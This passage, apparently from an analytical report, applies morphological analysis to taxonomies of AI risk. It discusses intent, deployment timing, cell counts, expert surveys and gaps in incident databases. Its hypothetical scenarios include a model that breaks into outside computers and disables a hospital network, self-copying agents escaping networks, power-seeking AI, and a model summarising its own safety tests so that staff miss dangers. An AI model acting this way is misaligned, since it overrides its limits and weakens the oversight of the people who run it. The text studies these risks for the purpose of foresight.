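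Slattery and colleagues define intent by expectation, so somebody has to decide what an AI system expected.

In one of Critch and Russell's fictional stories, the same event can be classed as intentional or unintentional, depending on which harm the analyst has in mind. A company releases an assistant that drafts emails and privately explains its suggestions. The assistant learns from users' approval, and users approve more often when it makes them nervous about offending the other person. Over several years people become anxious and distrustful, which the company never wanted. The assistant made users nervous as a means to approval, so that harm could count as intentional, but the general decline in trust did not increase approval, so it could count as unintentional.

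To judge whether an AI system intended a harm, it helps to name the harm first and then ask whether it helped the system reach its goal. Internal records of the system's planning could also show that it predicted the harm. An analyst inventing a scenario does not need this evidence, because they can choose what the system predicted and intended. Intent is hard to determine only when someone has to classify an actual incident.

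Chin's competency dimension partly avoids the problem. A sudden AI takeover requires a system that can make and carry out plans, whether or not it intends the catastrophe. Observers can often tell whether a system succeeded at something unwanted or failed at something wanted, even if they can't tell what it expected. But competency doesn't replace intent, because a system can be very good at a task and have no information about the damage it does.

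An intent dimension also has to handle people who foresee a possible harm but don't want it. Turchin and Denkenberger give a separate column to people who knowingly accept a small chance of disaster for profit or fame. Critch and Russell's "willful indifference" covers companies that expect harm as a side effect and carry on. Slattery and colleagues' definition counts an expected side effect as intentional, while Critch and Russell reserve that word for harm that somebody wants. A two-valued dimension has to class the harm these companies cause as either intentional or unintentional. The definition in the table above classes it as intentional, like harm caused by terrorists, which is defensible as long as everyone using the field knows it.

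### When is a model deployed?

The timing of a risk can mean when a system becomes dangerous, when somebody acts, or when people suffer. Yampolskiy uses the first. Slattery and colleagues classify a risk by when it occurs, but their example of a risk before deployment is bad code that creates vulnerabilities, which may hurt nobody until an attacker finds them years later. Dating the decision or action that causes the harm is more useful for prevention, because that is what someone would have to stop.

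Yampolskiy did not define "deployment", so Slattery and colleagues took it to mean that end users, and not just developers, are using the product. They acknowledge that companies now release, monitor, retrain and re-release models with no clear break between the stages. If a company retrains a popular chatbot on corrupted data, for example, the mistake happens after the chatbot was first deployed but before the new version is deployed. Applying the dimension to each version separately solves this case.

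Use inside the company is harder to classify. AI developers often put a model to work before they release it, for example by letting it write and run their own software. Under the end-user definition, this still counts as "before deployment", as does a model that has never left a test environment, although one could argue that the company's engineers are end users. The risks are different enough to justify a third value, "in internal use", because a model in internal use may have access to the company's code and computers, while one in a test environment should have no access to anything valuable.

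Adding a third value for timing would increase the number of cells from 96 to 144. Also adding a third value for intent, to cover harm that the actor foresees but does not want, would increase it to 216.

For self-improving AI, Yampolskiy finds the line between before and after deployment "very blurry" and suggests dividing the timeline at the point where the system surpasses human intelligence. Turchin and Denkenberger use power as their measure of time throughout. But a system's capability doesn't determine whether it has been deployed. An extremely capable model can remain unreleased in a laboratory while millions of people use a much weaker one. An analyst interested in future systems could add capability as another dimension, but should not replace timing with it.

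### Scale as a result

Actor, intent, autonomy and timing describe how a harm comes about, while scale describes its outcome. The same attack on a power company could black out one town or a whole country, depending on how the grid is built and how quickly engineers respond. Slattery and colleagues classify causes and harms separately, after finding that the frameworks they reviewed tended to deal with one or the other.

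Scale also tends to combine how many people a risk affects with how badly it affects them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reproduces a grid by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that puts these on separate axes, one running from one person to nearly all future generations and the other from barely noticeable to crushing. Because a minor annoyance to a billion people is very different from the death of a thousand, the scale dimension in the 96-cell field covers only how far the harm spreads. Severity is assessed separately for each scenario.

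Scale can be treated as a cause. Critch and Russell ask what impact the creators expected, which describes their planning rather than the outcome. They also point out that the right behaviour for an AI system depends on how many copies are running. A bot that persuades one person to have lunch in Central Park gives that person a pleasant walk, but a million copies giving the same advice would produce a dangerous crowd. A developer can know and limit the number of copies.

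Although scale is an outcome, it is still useful as a prompt. To explain how a harm to one person could become a harm to a country, the analyst has to find a mechanism, such as copying, imitation or a shared supplier. The simplest procedure is to cross the other four dimensions first, which gives 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 24 cells, and then ask how the harm in each scenario could spread. Crossing all five makes sense for an analyst who wants to be sure of considering every scale, but it produces four times as many cells.

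### One agent or many

None of the five dimensions records how many agents take part. On 6 May 2010, trading algorithms from many companies reacted to one another and briefly erased about a trillion dollars from the value of the US stock market. This "flash crash" would fall under unintentional harm by an AI acting alone after deployment, as would an accident caused by a single self-driving car that misreads the road. A better algorithm might prevent the car accident, but improving any one trading algorithm might have made little difference to the flash crash, because it came from the way the algorithms interacted.

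Turchin and Denkenberger put many agents in the same dimension as human and AI agency, so their grid does not distinguish many people from many machines. Chin's polarity dimension separates the number of agents from their kind. Adding it would double the 96-cell field to 192 cells, a reasonable increase for anyone who wants to find structural risks as well as accidents and misuse.

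## What comes out when dimensions of AI risk are crossed?

Crossing five dimensions of AI risk can produce a list short enough to read in an afternoon. Shortening it further is harder, because a consistency check removes very little. The illustrative field below, made for this text, shows why. It divides human actors into four kinds, since a government and a teenager with a laptop have very different resources. It also has a separate value for harm that somebody knowingly risks.

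| Dimension | Values |
|---|---|
| Actor | State; AI developer; other organisation; individual |
| Intent | Harm intended; harm knowingly risked; harm unforeseen |
| Autonomy | The AI only answers; it acts with a person's approval of each step; it acts without approval |
| Scale | Local; national; global |
| Timing | Before release; after release |

These values give 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 216 cells and 89 value pairs. The enlarged version of the 96-cell field also had 216 cells, by coincidence.

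An employee who sabotages an employer's model counts as an individual, not as the AI developer, because the employee made the harmful decision. "Other organisation" covers everything from a hospital to a criminal gang. For now, an AI system cannot be the actor, so if one turns against its owners, the harm is classified under whoever built or ran it.

Here are six of the cells, each with a scenario that fits:

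| Actor | Intent | Autonomy | Scale | Timing | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Intended | Only answers | National | After | A government makes a popular chatbot give opposition voters the wrong polling date |
| State | Unforeseen | Acts without approval | National | Before | A ministry tries out an unfinished system on live records, and it stops pension payments across the country |
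| AI developer | Intended | Only answers | National | Before | Executives use an unreleased model's advice to manipulate the stock market |
| AI developer | Knowingly risked | Acts without approval | Global | Before | A company gives an unreleased model internet access despite earlier escapes, and it spreads malicious software worldwide |
| Other organisation | Unforeseen | Acts with approval | Local | After | A hospital's AI drafts discharge orders, and busy doctors approve some that send patients home too early |
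| Individual | Intended | Only answers | Local | After | A stalker has a chatbot work out a victim's address from holiday photographs |

The hospital and stalker scenarios are close to risks people already worry about. The stock market scenario is less obvious, and someone who thought of AI developers only as careless might never write it. But each cell supplied only five values. The writer added the photographs, the pension records and the tired doctors, so two analysts working through the same 216 cells could produce quite different lists.

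### Four pairs that look impossible

An analyst who wanted fewer cells might strike out four of the 89 pairs. Only the developer, or a state that can compel it, seems to have access to a model before release, which rules out other organisations and individuals at that stage. One person seems too weak to do global harm, and a system that only answers questions seems unable to affect the whole world.

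| Pair struck out | Cells that contain it | Cells newly removed | Cells left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other organisation + before release | 27 | 27 | 189 |
| Individual + before release | 27 | 27 | 162 |
| Individual + global | 18 | 9 | 153 |
| Only answers + global | 24 | 15 | 138 |

The numbers in the middle columns differ where an earlier strike had already removed some of the cells. For example, an earlier strike had already removed half of the 18 cells in which an individual does global harm, because those cells cover risks that occur before release.

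The check leaves 138 cells, or 64 percent of the field, whereas Johansen's check of threats to Norway left fewer than 2 percent. Even this small reduction depends on exclusions that prove unjustified when re-examined.

### Theft, insiders and lone individuals

Striking out other organisations and individuals before release assumes that only authorised people can reach an unreleased model. A criminal gang could steal the model from the developer's servers. An employee could leak it or tamper with its training data. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024), a paper on structural risk, names espionage and poor safety practices as ways that autonomous agents built by a government for propaganda or cyberattacks could get loose in society.

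Restoring both pairs brings the field back to 180 cells, split evenly between risks that occur before release and risks that occur after it. This corrects a bias toward risks after release, since without the pairs only 48 of the 138 remaining cells describe risks before release, the stage that published risk lists already cover least.

Restoring only the pair "individual" and "global" adds just six cells, for a total of 144. They include some of the most feared cases in the whole field:

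| Intent | The AI acts with approval of each step | The AI acts without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | Someone uses an AI assistant to produce a pathogen and start a pandemic | Someone releases a self-copying agent with orders to destroy computer systems |
| Knowingly risked | An amateur biologist modifies a virus with an assistant's help, aware that it could escape | Someone releases a self-copying agent to earn money, aware that nobody could recall it |
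| Unforeseen | The volunteer who maintains a widely used program approves AI-written code with a flaw that later disables systems worldwide | A student's experimental agent copies itself out of a university network |

People disagree about how far such cases are possible. Johansen included individuals in the Norwegian field partly because technology increasingly enables them to threaten people and states. Kilian argues that large language models lower the barriers further because they are widely available and can help even non-experts with cyberattacks or weapons. One of Kilian's examples is an AI system for drug discovery that produced thousands of new chemical weapon variants in under six hours after researchers deliberately repurposed it. But designing a molecule is a long way from making and spreading it, and specialists ran that system, so the example is weaker evidence of what amateurs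 could do than of what the technology can do.

Kilian also mentions NotPetya, a computer worm that spread well beyond its original targets in 2017. It is good evidence that self-copying software can spread out of control, but not that one person could build something as destructive, since Western governments blamed it on Russian military intelligence. Still, neither example gives a firm reason to discard the pair.

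An analyst could reasonably mark the pair "only answers" and "global" as unlikely, but could not reasonably rule it out either. People act on the answers they get, and one model can give the same flawed answer in every country. The drug-discovery system itself only proposed molecules.

| Pairs restored | Cells |
|---|---|
| None | 138 |
| Individual + global | 144 |
| Only answers + global | 153 |
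| Other organisation + before release; individual + before release | 180 |
| All three pairs that involve an actor | 192 |
| All four | 216 |

As in the Norwegian matrix, the effect of one judgement depends on the others. Restoring "individual" and "global" adds 6 cells to the field of 138 but 12 to the field of 180, where individuals can also act before release.

### Why so little drops out

Johansen's group eliminated about two-thirds of its pairs. In the AI field, only four of 89 pairs looked impossible, and there is a fair case for keeping those four as well.

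The choice of dimensions partly explains this. In the Norwegian field, an actor's goal limits which methods make sense, and the method limits the means, since nobody can occupy territory with economic sanctions. The AI dimensions constrain one another much less. An analyst who knows that a state caused a harm can infer almost nothing about how autonomous the system was. This independence is desirable, but it means a consistency check rules out fewer combinations.

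The subject also affects how many combinations can be ruled out. Johansen could assess Russia's military capacity, but nobody has a comparable inventory of what one person with an AI system can do now, let alone in five years. Ritchey doesn't consider a large number of surviving combinations a fault in itself, provided it reflects the problem and not careless work.

An analyst of AI risks should therefore expect to keep most of the 216 cells and sort them by other tests, such as whether anyone can describe how a harm would happen and how bad it would be. This is manageable, because a first reading of all the cells takes less than four hours at one minute each.

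### The AI system as a fifth actor

The field does not yet include an AI system that acts on its own account. Adding AI as a fifth actor raises the number of cells from 216 to 270 and the number of pairs from 89 to 100. Critch (2025) provides a precedent in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, which classifies ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans. If the killing was intended, Critch asks whether states, institutions, individuals or the AI itself intended it.

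The difficulty is that "intent" now becomes contested. Suppose a developer's tests show that a model sometimes breaks into outside computers to finish a task. The developer releases it anyway, and it disables a hospital's network. With four actors, this is a harm that the developer knowingly risked. With five, it may also be a harm that the AI caused, and the analyst has to choose an intent for it:

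- **Intended**, if disabling the network was part of the model's plan.
- **Knowingly risked**, if the model predicted the damage and went ahead.
- **Unforeseen**, if it had no information about what the computers were for.

Investigators with full records of the model's reasoning might still disagree, and some people would reject the question altogether because they believe that AI systems cannot intend or know anything. An analyst with that view would remove 36 of the 54 new cells, while one who defines intent by the goal a system's behaviour serves would keep them all. Two competent people could produce very different fields from the same five dimensions.

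*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) avoids much of this trouble by using different dimensions for different kinds of crisis. It defines six dimensions with two values each and selects three for each class of scenario:

| Scenario class | Dimensions selected |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Concentration, harm type, recursive self-improvement |
| Power concentration | Intent, legitimacy, autonomy |
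| AI and biology | Intent, legitimacy, concentration |
| AI and cyberattacks | Intent, concentration, autonomy |

"Concentration" is how few actors hold or use the capability, and "harm type" is whether the harm is tangible. "Recursive self-improvement" is whether AI has begun to improve itself in a repeating cycle. The dimensions for loss of control don't include intent, so planners can describe such a crisis without first determining what the AI intended.

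Crossing three two-way dimensions gives 8 cells per class, or 32 in all, whereas crossing all six within every class would give 256. The smaller grid has no cell for some combinations. For example, an analyst could not use the loss-of-control dimensions to distinguish an AI system that someone deliberately set loose from one that escaped.

The 216-cell field also lacks the "legitimacy" dimension, which records whether an actor has authority to use a capability for a given purpose. Without it, a government that uses its own surveillance system against political opponents might share a cell with a rogue agency that does so illegally.

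### Fourteen dimensions and fifteen million cells

*Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022), published in *Futures* in August 2023, crossed fourteen dimensions of how advanced AI might arrive and what could go wrong. This much larger field of combinations tests whether expert ratings can sort them when a consistency check cannot.

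Six of the dimensions concern the technology:

- how capable AI becomes
- how fast the transition is
- how widely the systems spread
- when they arrive
- which technical approach succeeds
- what speeds it up

Three more cover competition between developers, the main class of risk, and the main technical danger. The other five concern control: safety techniques, international governance, safety practices in companies, who develops advanced AI first, and where.

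Most of these dimensions describe the world in which a harm occurs, so a cell is closer to a possible future than to a single risk. For example, misuse, system failure and structural risk are the three values of one dimension.

Four dimensions have four values each and ten have three, which gives 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 cells. The survey's author, posting on the forum LessWrong as Kakili, had put the number at "tens of millions of options" before any ranking, and hoped that expert ratings would reduce it. The paper usually gives the total number of values as 47 and occasionally as 42, but the values in these dimensions add up to 46.

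The call for participants made a similar mistake. It illustrated the method with three dimensions of five values each and said they produced 75 scenarios. Three such dimensions have 75 value pairs, but 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 cells. A count of 75 cells would be correct for a 5 × 5 × 3 field, like Ritchey's colours, textures and sizes, so the call may have misdescribed that example. Confusing pairs with cells would matter little in an illustration, but the study itself also treats pairs of values as scenarios.

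Kilian and colleagues sought respondents at universities, AI companies with safety teams and organisations concerned with existential risk, and also on AI alignment forums and at conferences. They received 79 completed surveys on likelihood and 42 on impact. Many experts found it hard to answer the impact questions with confidence because the questions were so speculative. Kilian and colleagues acknowledge that the sample had a strong Western bias. While the survey was open, Kakili conceded that it was "rather ambiguous".

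### From ratings to four futures

Respondents rated every value separately, once for how likely it was and once for how much it would affect society and security. They did not rate combinations. Kilian and colleagues turned the ratings into scenarios in four steps:

1. Average the respondents' ratings for each value.
2. Combine the values two at a time, averaging their scores again.
3. Sort the resulting 1,120 pairs into four groups with similar scores, using a standard clustering algorithm called k-means.
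4. Match values to the groups and write a description of each future.

The four futures run from low impact to very high impact:

| Future | How advanced AI arrives | When | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Slowly, through scattered innovators, as countries turn inward | After about 2062 | Misuse, especially cyberattacks |
| Accelerating Change | At moderate speed, through competing technology giants | About 2042–2062 | Change that outpaces institutions |
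| Shadow Intelligent Networks | Unexpectedly, from many simpler systems that interact across networks | About 2042–2062 | Distributed systems with the wrong goals |
| Emergence | Suddenly, in a centralised programme outside the West during an arms race | Before 2042 | AI that seeks power |

The paper's consistency check seems to have removed almost no pairs. The appendix defines fifteen dimensions, not fourteen, which give 1,119 pairs in total, and the analysis used 1,120. The paper's example of an inconsistent pair is a value matched with itself, which is not a pair in the usual sense.

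Some pairs of values contradict each other, such as "low" capability and a "fast" transition. "Low" capability means that AI stays roughly as capable as it was in 2022, while a "fast" transition means that a human-level system improves itself into a superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. Excluding that single pair would have removed one-sixteenth of the field, or 944,784 cells.

Averaging the scores cannot make up for the missing check. In the paper's example, human-level AI has a likelihood of 0.51 and a competitive transition 0.55, so the pair gets 0.53. But a pair cannot be more likely than its less likely member, so the score should be at most 0.51. The average also doesn't reflect whether the values fit together. In the paper, a fast transition scores 0.44 when paired with an arrival date more than 40 years away and 0.435 with one less than 20 years away. Yet the same study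 found a strong negative correlation between respondents' ratings for a fast transition and for the distant date.

The likelihood scores are better read as ratings of how plausible each value seemed to respondents in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, than as probabilities. The three arrival periods score 0.42, 0.66 and 0.43, which add up to 1.51. Probabilities could add up to at most 1, since advanced AI can first arrive in only one of the periods.

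Kilian and colleagues grouped pairs by score and then built four scenarios around the groups, rather than filtering fifteen million cells down to four. Some of the combinations are unusual. In Accelerating Change, for instance, the main driver of progress is AI that learns through a real or simulated body, and safety standards improve despite geopolitical rivalry. Kilian and colleagues note that similar scenarios rarely include such features. Crossing dimensions ought to produce surprises like this, but nobody tested whether the values fit together, so it is hard to tell whether an unusual combination is a discovery or an accident of the scoring.

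The ratings are more informative than the futures. Respondents considered it fairly likely that advanced AI would spread among several leading companies and countries (0.66), and less likely that one laboratory or government would keep it to itself (0.38). They also doubted that the transition would be fast (0.45), but rated the impact of a fast transition at 0.88, the highest of any speed. Keeping only the most likely values would have dropped the speed that respondents thought would matter most. The six cells in which an individual does global harm could easily be dropped for the same reason.

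Kilian and colleagues also found two clusters of values whose ratings tended to move together. One combines a fast transition, arrival within 20 years, an arms race, weak governance and AI that seeks influence. The other combines slow or widely distributed development with cooperation and strong governance. Respondents seem to have had familiar stories in mind even though they rated the elements separately. An analyst looking for neglected risks could examine combinations that take one value from each cluster, such as a fast transition under strong international governance.

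Later work has used morphological analysis more modestly or used other tools instead. In *Advanced AI*, a study from the Centre for Future Generations, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) combined morphological analysis with expert consultation to write five scenarios for policymakers, including some in which AI capabilities plateau.

Kilian now recommends simulation. In an agent-based model, researchers define agents such as companies, governments and criminals, give each one rules of behaviour, and run the simulation hundreds or thousands of times to see what develops. Unlike a pair or an average, this could show how one value changes another over time, such as whether an arms race weakens safety practices. Kilian warns that a simulation with too many agents stops being useful. Researchers also still have to choose the rules, and a simulation that gave individuals no way to steal an unreleased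 AI model would miss the same risks as the analyst who struck out that pair.

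## What does an empty cell tell us?

An analyst can learn very little from an empty cell alone, because it can be empty for at least five reasons. Once the analyst has a field and has kept most of its cells, the natural next step is to sort known risks or incidents into the cells and see which stay empty. Most of those empty cells probably aren't overlooked dangers.

| Why the cell is empty | Example | How to check |
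|---|---|---|
| The combination is impossible | Somebody runs a disinformation campaign by accident | Read the definitions |
| It is possible but has not happened | One person uses an AI system to start a pandemic | Look in lists of feared risks as well as incident records |
| It has happened but nobody reported it | An unreleased model deletes some of its developer's files, and the company quietly restores them | Ask people who work there |
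| Somebody recorded it under another label | A lawyer cites court cases that a chatbot invented, and the person filing the incident names the chatbot as the cause | Search the original descriptions instead of the labels |
| Nobody has thought of it | Staff trust an unreleased model's summary of its own safety tests and miss a dangerous result (a candidate only) | Rule out the other four, then search the literature |

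A combination gives the analyst a new risk only if nobody has thought of it before. A pandemic that has not happened may still deserve years of preparation, and an unreported accident matters to the people it hurt, but somebody already knows about both dangers. The last row can hold only candidates, because an analyst cannot prove that nobody else has had the same idea.

The same cell can also be empty in one record and crowded in another. Incident databases have nothing under AI-assisted pandemics, but lists of catastrophic risks often include them, because the lists show what people have imagined and the databases show only what has happened and been noticed. A cell that is empty in both is a better candidate for an overlooked risk than one that is empty in only one.

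### Why Mendeleev could trust his gaps

The Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the known elements in a table by atomic weight and chemical behaviour, which left some cells empty. In 1871 he predicted that an unknown element would fill the cell below silicon, with an atomic weight of about 72 and a density of about 5.5 grams per cubic centimetre. In 1886 chemists found germanium, which has an atomic weight of 72.6 and a density of 5.3. Gallium and scandium had already filled two other empty cells.

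These predictions worked because the table followed a regularity in nature. Chemical properties repeat as atomic weight increases, so Mendeleev could estimate a missing element's properties from its neighbours above, below and on either side. Physicists later explained the pattern by how electrons are arranged in atoms.

No known law connects the cells in a taxonomy of AI risks. An analyst who knows a great deal about people deliberately misusing released systems, and about AI systems failing by accident after release, cannot infer from this whether AI systems will deliberately do harm before release, let alone how often or how badly. The empty cell results from the analyst's choice of dimensions, and other dimensions would leave different cells empty.

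Mendeleev's periodic table had no gap for argon, which chemists discovered in 1894, because it had no column for argon's family of elements. Mendeleev also later predicted an element lighter than hydrogen, but no such element exists.

### When to merge or drop a cell

Social scientists have to decide what to do with empty cells whenever they cross several variables. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld (1937) set out ways of reducing the number of cells in *Some Remarks on the Typological Procedures in Social Research*, and Allen Barton (1955) developed them in *The Concept of Property-Space in Social Research*. Colin Elman (2005) adapted them to political science in *Explanatory Typologies in Qualitative Studies of International Politics*. Four of the methods bear on AI risks:

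- **Logical compression** removes combinations that are impossible or extremely unlikely. Ritchey's consistency check does the same job.
- **Empirical compression** removes combinations without any known cases.
- **Pragmatic compression** merges neighbouring cells when the difference between them does not matter for the purpose. Johansen's scenario classes are an example.
- **Indexing** gives each value a number of points and merges all the cells with the same total.

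Empirical compression makes sense for a historian who wants to explain wars that took place, but it defeats the purpose of a search for unfamiliar risks because it discards the empty cells that might contain them. Indexing is nearly as bad because it can give the same score to risks that have almost nothing in common. If a company added up points for autonomy and scale, a chatbot that misleads people all over the world might get the same total as a warehouse robot that injures one worker.

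Cells, like pairs, should stay unless there is a firm reason to drop them. An analyst should merge two cells only if the same people would respond to both in the same way. For example, a security team might respond in the same way whether a criminal gang or a rival company stole an unreleased model, but a prosecutor probably would not.

Lazarsfeld also described the reverse procedure, "substruction", in which a researcher takes a list of types and works out the dimensions behind it. This can reveal a missing type. For example, the dimensions behind the list of accident, misuse and structural risk produce a fourth cell that the list doesn't name.

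### Blank cells in the AI Risk Repository

The 2026 version of the AI Risk Repository contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents, which makes it a good place to look for empty cells. Slattery and colleagues could code 1,480 of them by cause. Most of the other entries were too vague or did not describe a risk.

| Dimension | Shares of the coded risks |
|---|---|
| Who causes the harm | AI 42%, human 38%, other 20% |
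| Intent | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other 30% |
| Timing | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, other 25% |

Each of these dimensions looks well covered on its own, except for the period before deployment. Empty cells appear when Slattery and colleagues cross the dimensions with the kind of harm. The rows below come from their table, which is shown only in part, and a dash marks a cell with no coded risks. The rest of each row falls under "other".

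| Kind of harm | Human, intentional | Human, unintentional | AI, intentional | AI, unintentional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 68% | – | 7% | – |
| False or misleading information | 2% | – | 4% | 55% |
| Security weaknesses of AI systems and attacks on them | 69% | 5% | – | 5% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 2% | 38% | 7% | 5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 1% | 4% | 51% | 6% |
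| AI welfare and rights | – | 33% | – | – |

The blanks in the disinformation row follow from the definition. The category covers attempts to manipulate politics, opinion or behaviour, which are always intentional. People and AI systems also spread falsehoods unintentionally, but those cases belong in the row below.

That second row also has an empty cell, for people who spread false information without meaning to. Such cases are common. Lawyers in several countries have filed documents citing court cases that a chatbot made up, and their decision to file them misled the courts. But Slattery and colleagues code whatever the original document presents as the main cause, which for false information is usually the AI system, so the risk is in the Repository under another label.

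The risk of AI systems deliberately attacking other AI systems has a blank cell in the security row, but it takes up much of another row. The Repository has a separate category for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, which include hacking, and 67 percent of the risks there are intentional acts by AI. An analyst who looked only at the security row would find this blank more promising and mistake the risk for a new one.

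AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems could suffer, has too few entries for its empty cells to be informative. The percentages imply that the row contains only three risks. These can fill at most three of the nine combinations of cause and intent (counting "other"), so at least six must be empty. One of the empty cells covers people who deliberately mistreat a sentient AI system, even though Slattery and colleagues mention in their description of the category that people might intentionally treat sentient systems as if they were not sentient.

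The best candidate for a real gap is overreliance before deployment. Slattery and colleagues found no risks that clearly belong in this cell. They found that 88 percent of overreliance risks occur after deployment, and the documents either leave the timing of the other 12 percent open or spread it over both stages. But the developer's own staff can rely too much on a system before it is deployed, even though customers do not have it yet. They might let an unreleased model summarise the results of its own safety tests, gradually stop reading the full results, and miss evidence that the model is dangerous.

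That scenario is possible, and no other row obviously covers it. But some of the risks with unclear timing may include it, and people who study how AI laboratories use their own models may have described it in documents outside the 74. An empty cell is little more than a reason to look further.

### How full should a cell be?

A cell that isn't empty can still have suspiciously few risks, but an analyst can only judge this with an estimate of how many to expect. Without a law like Mendeleev's, the simplest assumption is that the dimensions are independent, so that knowing who caused a harm gives no information about intent or timing. A cell's expected share of all risks is then the product of the shares of risks that have each of its values.

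For intentional harm by an AI system before deployment, this gives:

0.42 × 0.35 × 0.13 = 0.019, or 1.9 percent

With 1,480 coded risks, the cell should contain about 28. The same calculation for all eight main cells gives these results:

| Cause, intent, timing | Expected share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Human, intentional, before | 1.7% | 2% |
| Human, unintentional, before | 1.7% | 3% |
| AI, intentional, before | 1.9% | Under 2% |
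| AI, unintentional, before | 1.9% | 2% |
| Human, intentional, after | 8.2% | 18% |
| Human, unintentional, after | 8.2% | 4% |
| AI, intentional, after | 9.1% | 5% |
| AI, unintentional, after | 9.1% | 14% |

The published table does not show whether the AI cell is empty, because Slattery and colleagues print a dot for every share below 2 percent. A cell with 28 risks would look the same as a cell with none. Anyone can check by copying the full database from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's web page *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, filtering it by the three values and counting the risks that remain.

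28 may be the wrong number to compare the count with, because the documents rarely describe AI systems as causing harm intentionally at any stage. The two published cells for such harm, after deployment and with unclear timing, add up to 8 percent, and the unpublished cell can add at most 2. Independence would predict 0.42 × 0.35, or almost 15 percent. If 13 percent of these risks occurred before deployment, the cell would contain between 15 and 19. A count of 16 would therefore show that the documents rarely cover intentional harm by AI, but not that they neglect the period before deployment in particular.

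The cells with the largest shortfalls are not empty. The expected count for unintentional harm by people after deployment is about 122 risks, but the actual count is about 59. For intentional harm by AI after deployment, the expected count is about 135 and the actual count is about 74. Almost a third of all coded risks involve either people who misuse a released system on purpose or released systems that do harm by accident, which are the old categories of misuse and accident. The 74 documents seem to present people mainly as deliberate wrongdoers and AI systems mainly as faulty machines, with less attention to well-meaning people who use a working system badly.

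These differences may not mean much. The dimensions of real risks need not be independent. The count also includes every description of a risk, so a risk that twenty documents mention counts twenty times. The usual tests of statistical significance therefore don't apply, because they assume that observations are independent of each other.

The expected numbers also change with the choice of documents. When the Repository first appeared in 2024, ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* gave the shares as 51 percent for AI, 34 percent for humans and 10 percent for risks during development. Those shares have since moved by 9, 4 and 3 points, presumably because the set of documents changed rather than the risks themselves.

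Independence is best used to decide where to look first. An analyst could calculate each cell's expected share, sort the cells by how far they fall short of it, and read the descriptions in the neighbouring cells to find out why.

### What incident records leave out

Records of actual events have even fewer cases before deployment. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, has machine-generated labels on the Repository's three dimensions for 988 incidents:

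| Value | Share of coded risks | Share of labelled incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI | 42% | 71% |
| Caused by humans | 38% | 28% |
| Intentional | 35% | 42% |
| Unintentional | 35% | 57% |
| Before deployment | 13% | 2% |
| After deployment | 62% | 97% |

Only 22 of these incidents happened before deployment. If the three dimensions were independent, about seven of the 988 would involve intentional harm by an AI system at that stage. With so few expected, finding only three or four would mean very little.

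The MIT AI Risk Initiative also classifies incidents from this database, and it finds the same shortage every year, with no more than a few percent of incidents occurring before deployment.

The difference probably has several causes. Some of it must be real, because a system used by millions of people has far more opportunities to cause harm than one in a laboratory. Some must also come from missing reports, because the database depends on voluntary submissions, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that this biases the sample. Labelling also accounts for some of it. If a company chooses biased training data and its hiring tool then rejects qualified applicants, reporters write about the applicants, and the incident is recorded as "after deployment" although the decision that caused it came before.

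Classifying incidents also loses detail. *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026), a guide to a tool for comparing risks, incidents and laws, notes that each incident is classified under one kind of harm even though many involve several. If a chatbot leaks a patient's records and also gives the patient dangerous advice, only one of the two harms is counted.

A much larger dataset might fill more cells. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) started from 683 million news records and other items, most of them in English or Chinese, and used language models to pick out reports of AI-related harm. It then grouped reports of the same event into 54,386 incidents. Each incident has one of eight causal types, which match the Repository's eight main cells. There is no "other" type, so even unclear cases must go into one of the eight.

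Zhang and colleagues kept a report only if it named an actor, a type of event, an AI system, and a time or place. About a third of the 777,100 reports on AI risks qualified. The rest were mostly commentary, which is sensible to remove when counting events. But a slow harm without a clear culprit or date, such as a general loss of trust in photographs, tends to appear only in commentary. The filter was also strict. In a test on 2,000 articles, it missed about a quarter of the reports that should have qualified.

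The labels are a greater problem for anyone interested in rare cells. The model that labelled all the incidents was 94 percent accurate on timing, but its F1 score was only 0.34. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its reported cases that are true. High accuracy is easy to achieve when nearly all incidents belong to one class. If 6 percent of incidents occurred before deployment, a model that labelled every incident "after deployment" would be 94 percent accurate but would find none of the earlier ones. A large difference between the two scores suggests that the model does badly on the rare class.

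Errors of this kind can empty a cell of incidents that belong in it and add others that don't. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 incidents happened before deployment. A model labels 50 of them correctly and wrongly adds 1 percent of the other 9,800, which is 98 incidents. The model would be more than 97 percent accurate overall, but its "before deployment" group would contain 148 incidents instead of 200, and about two-thirds of those 148 would not belong there.

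Zhang and colleagues also trained a larger model for the same task. It was slightly less accurate on timing, at 93 percent, but had an F1 score of 0.58. They used the smaller model for the full dataset. An analyst looking for gaps would do better with the larger one, because recognising rare incidents matters more than a small loss of accuracy on common ones.

An incident is placed in the right cell only if all three labels are correct. The smaller model was 80 percent accurate on who caused the harm, 78 percent on intent, and 94 percent on the third label. If its errors were independent, all three labels would be correct for 0.80 × 0.78 × 0.94, or about 59 percent of incidents. RiskNet can support broad statements about common types of harm, but we can infer little from an empty or nearly empty cell.

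Better models may reduce this problem. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), all eight models tested agreed with an expert consensus on causes more often than two human reviewers had agreed with each other. But the test used only ten incidents. At the database's rate of 2 percent, a random sample of ten would most likely include no incident from before deployment, so the result is almost no evidence of how well the models recognise one. A useful test would deliberately include a few dozen rare cases.

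### What developers imagine

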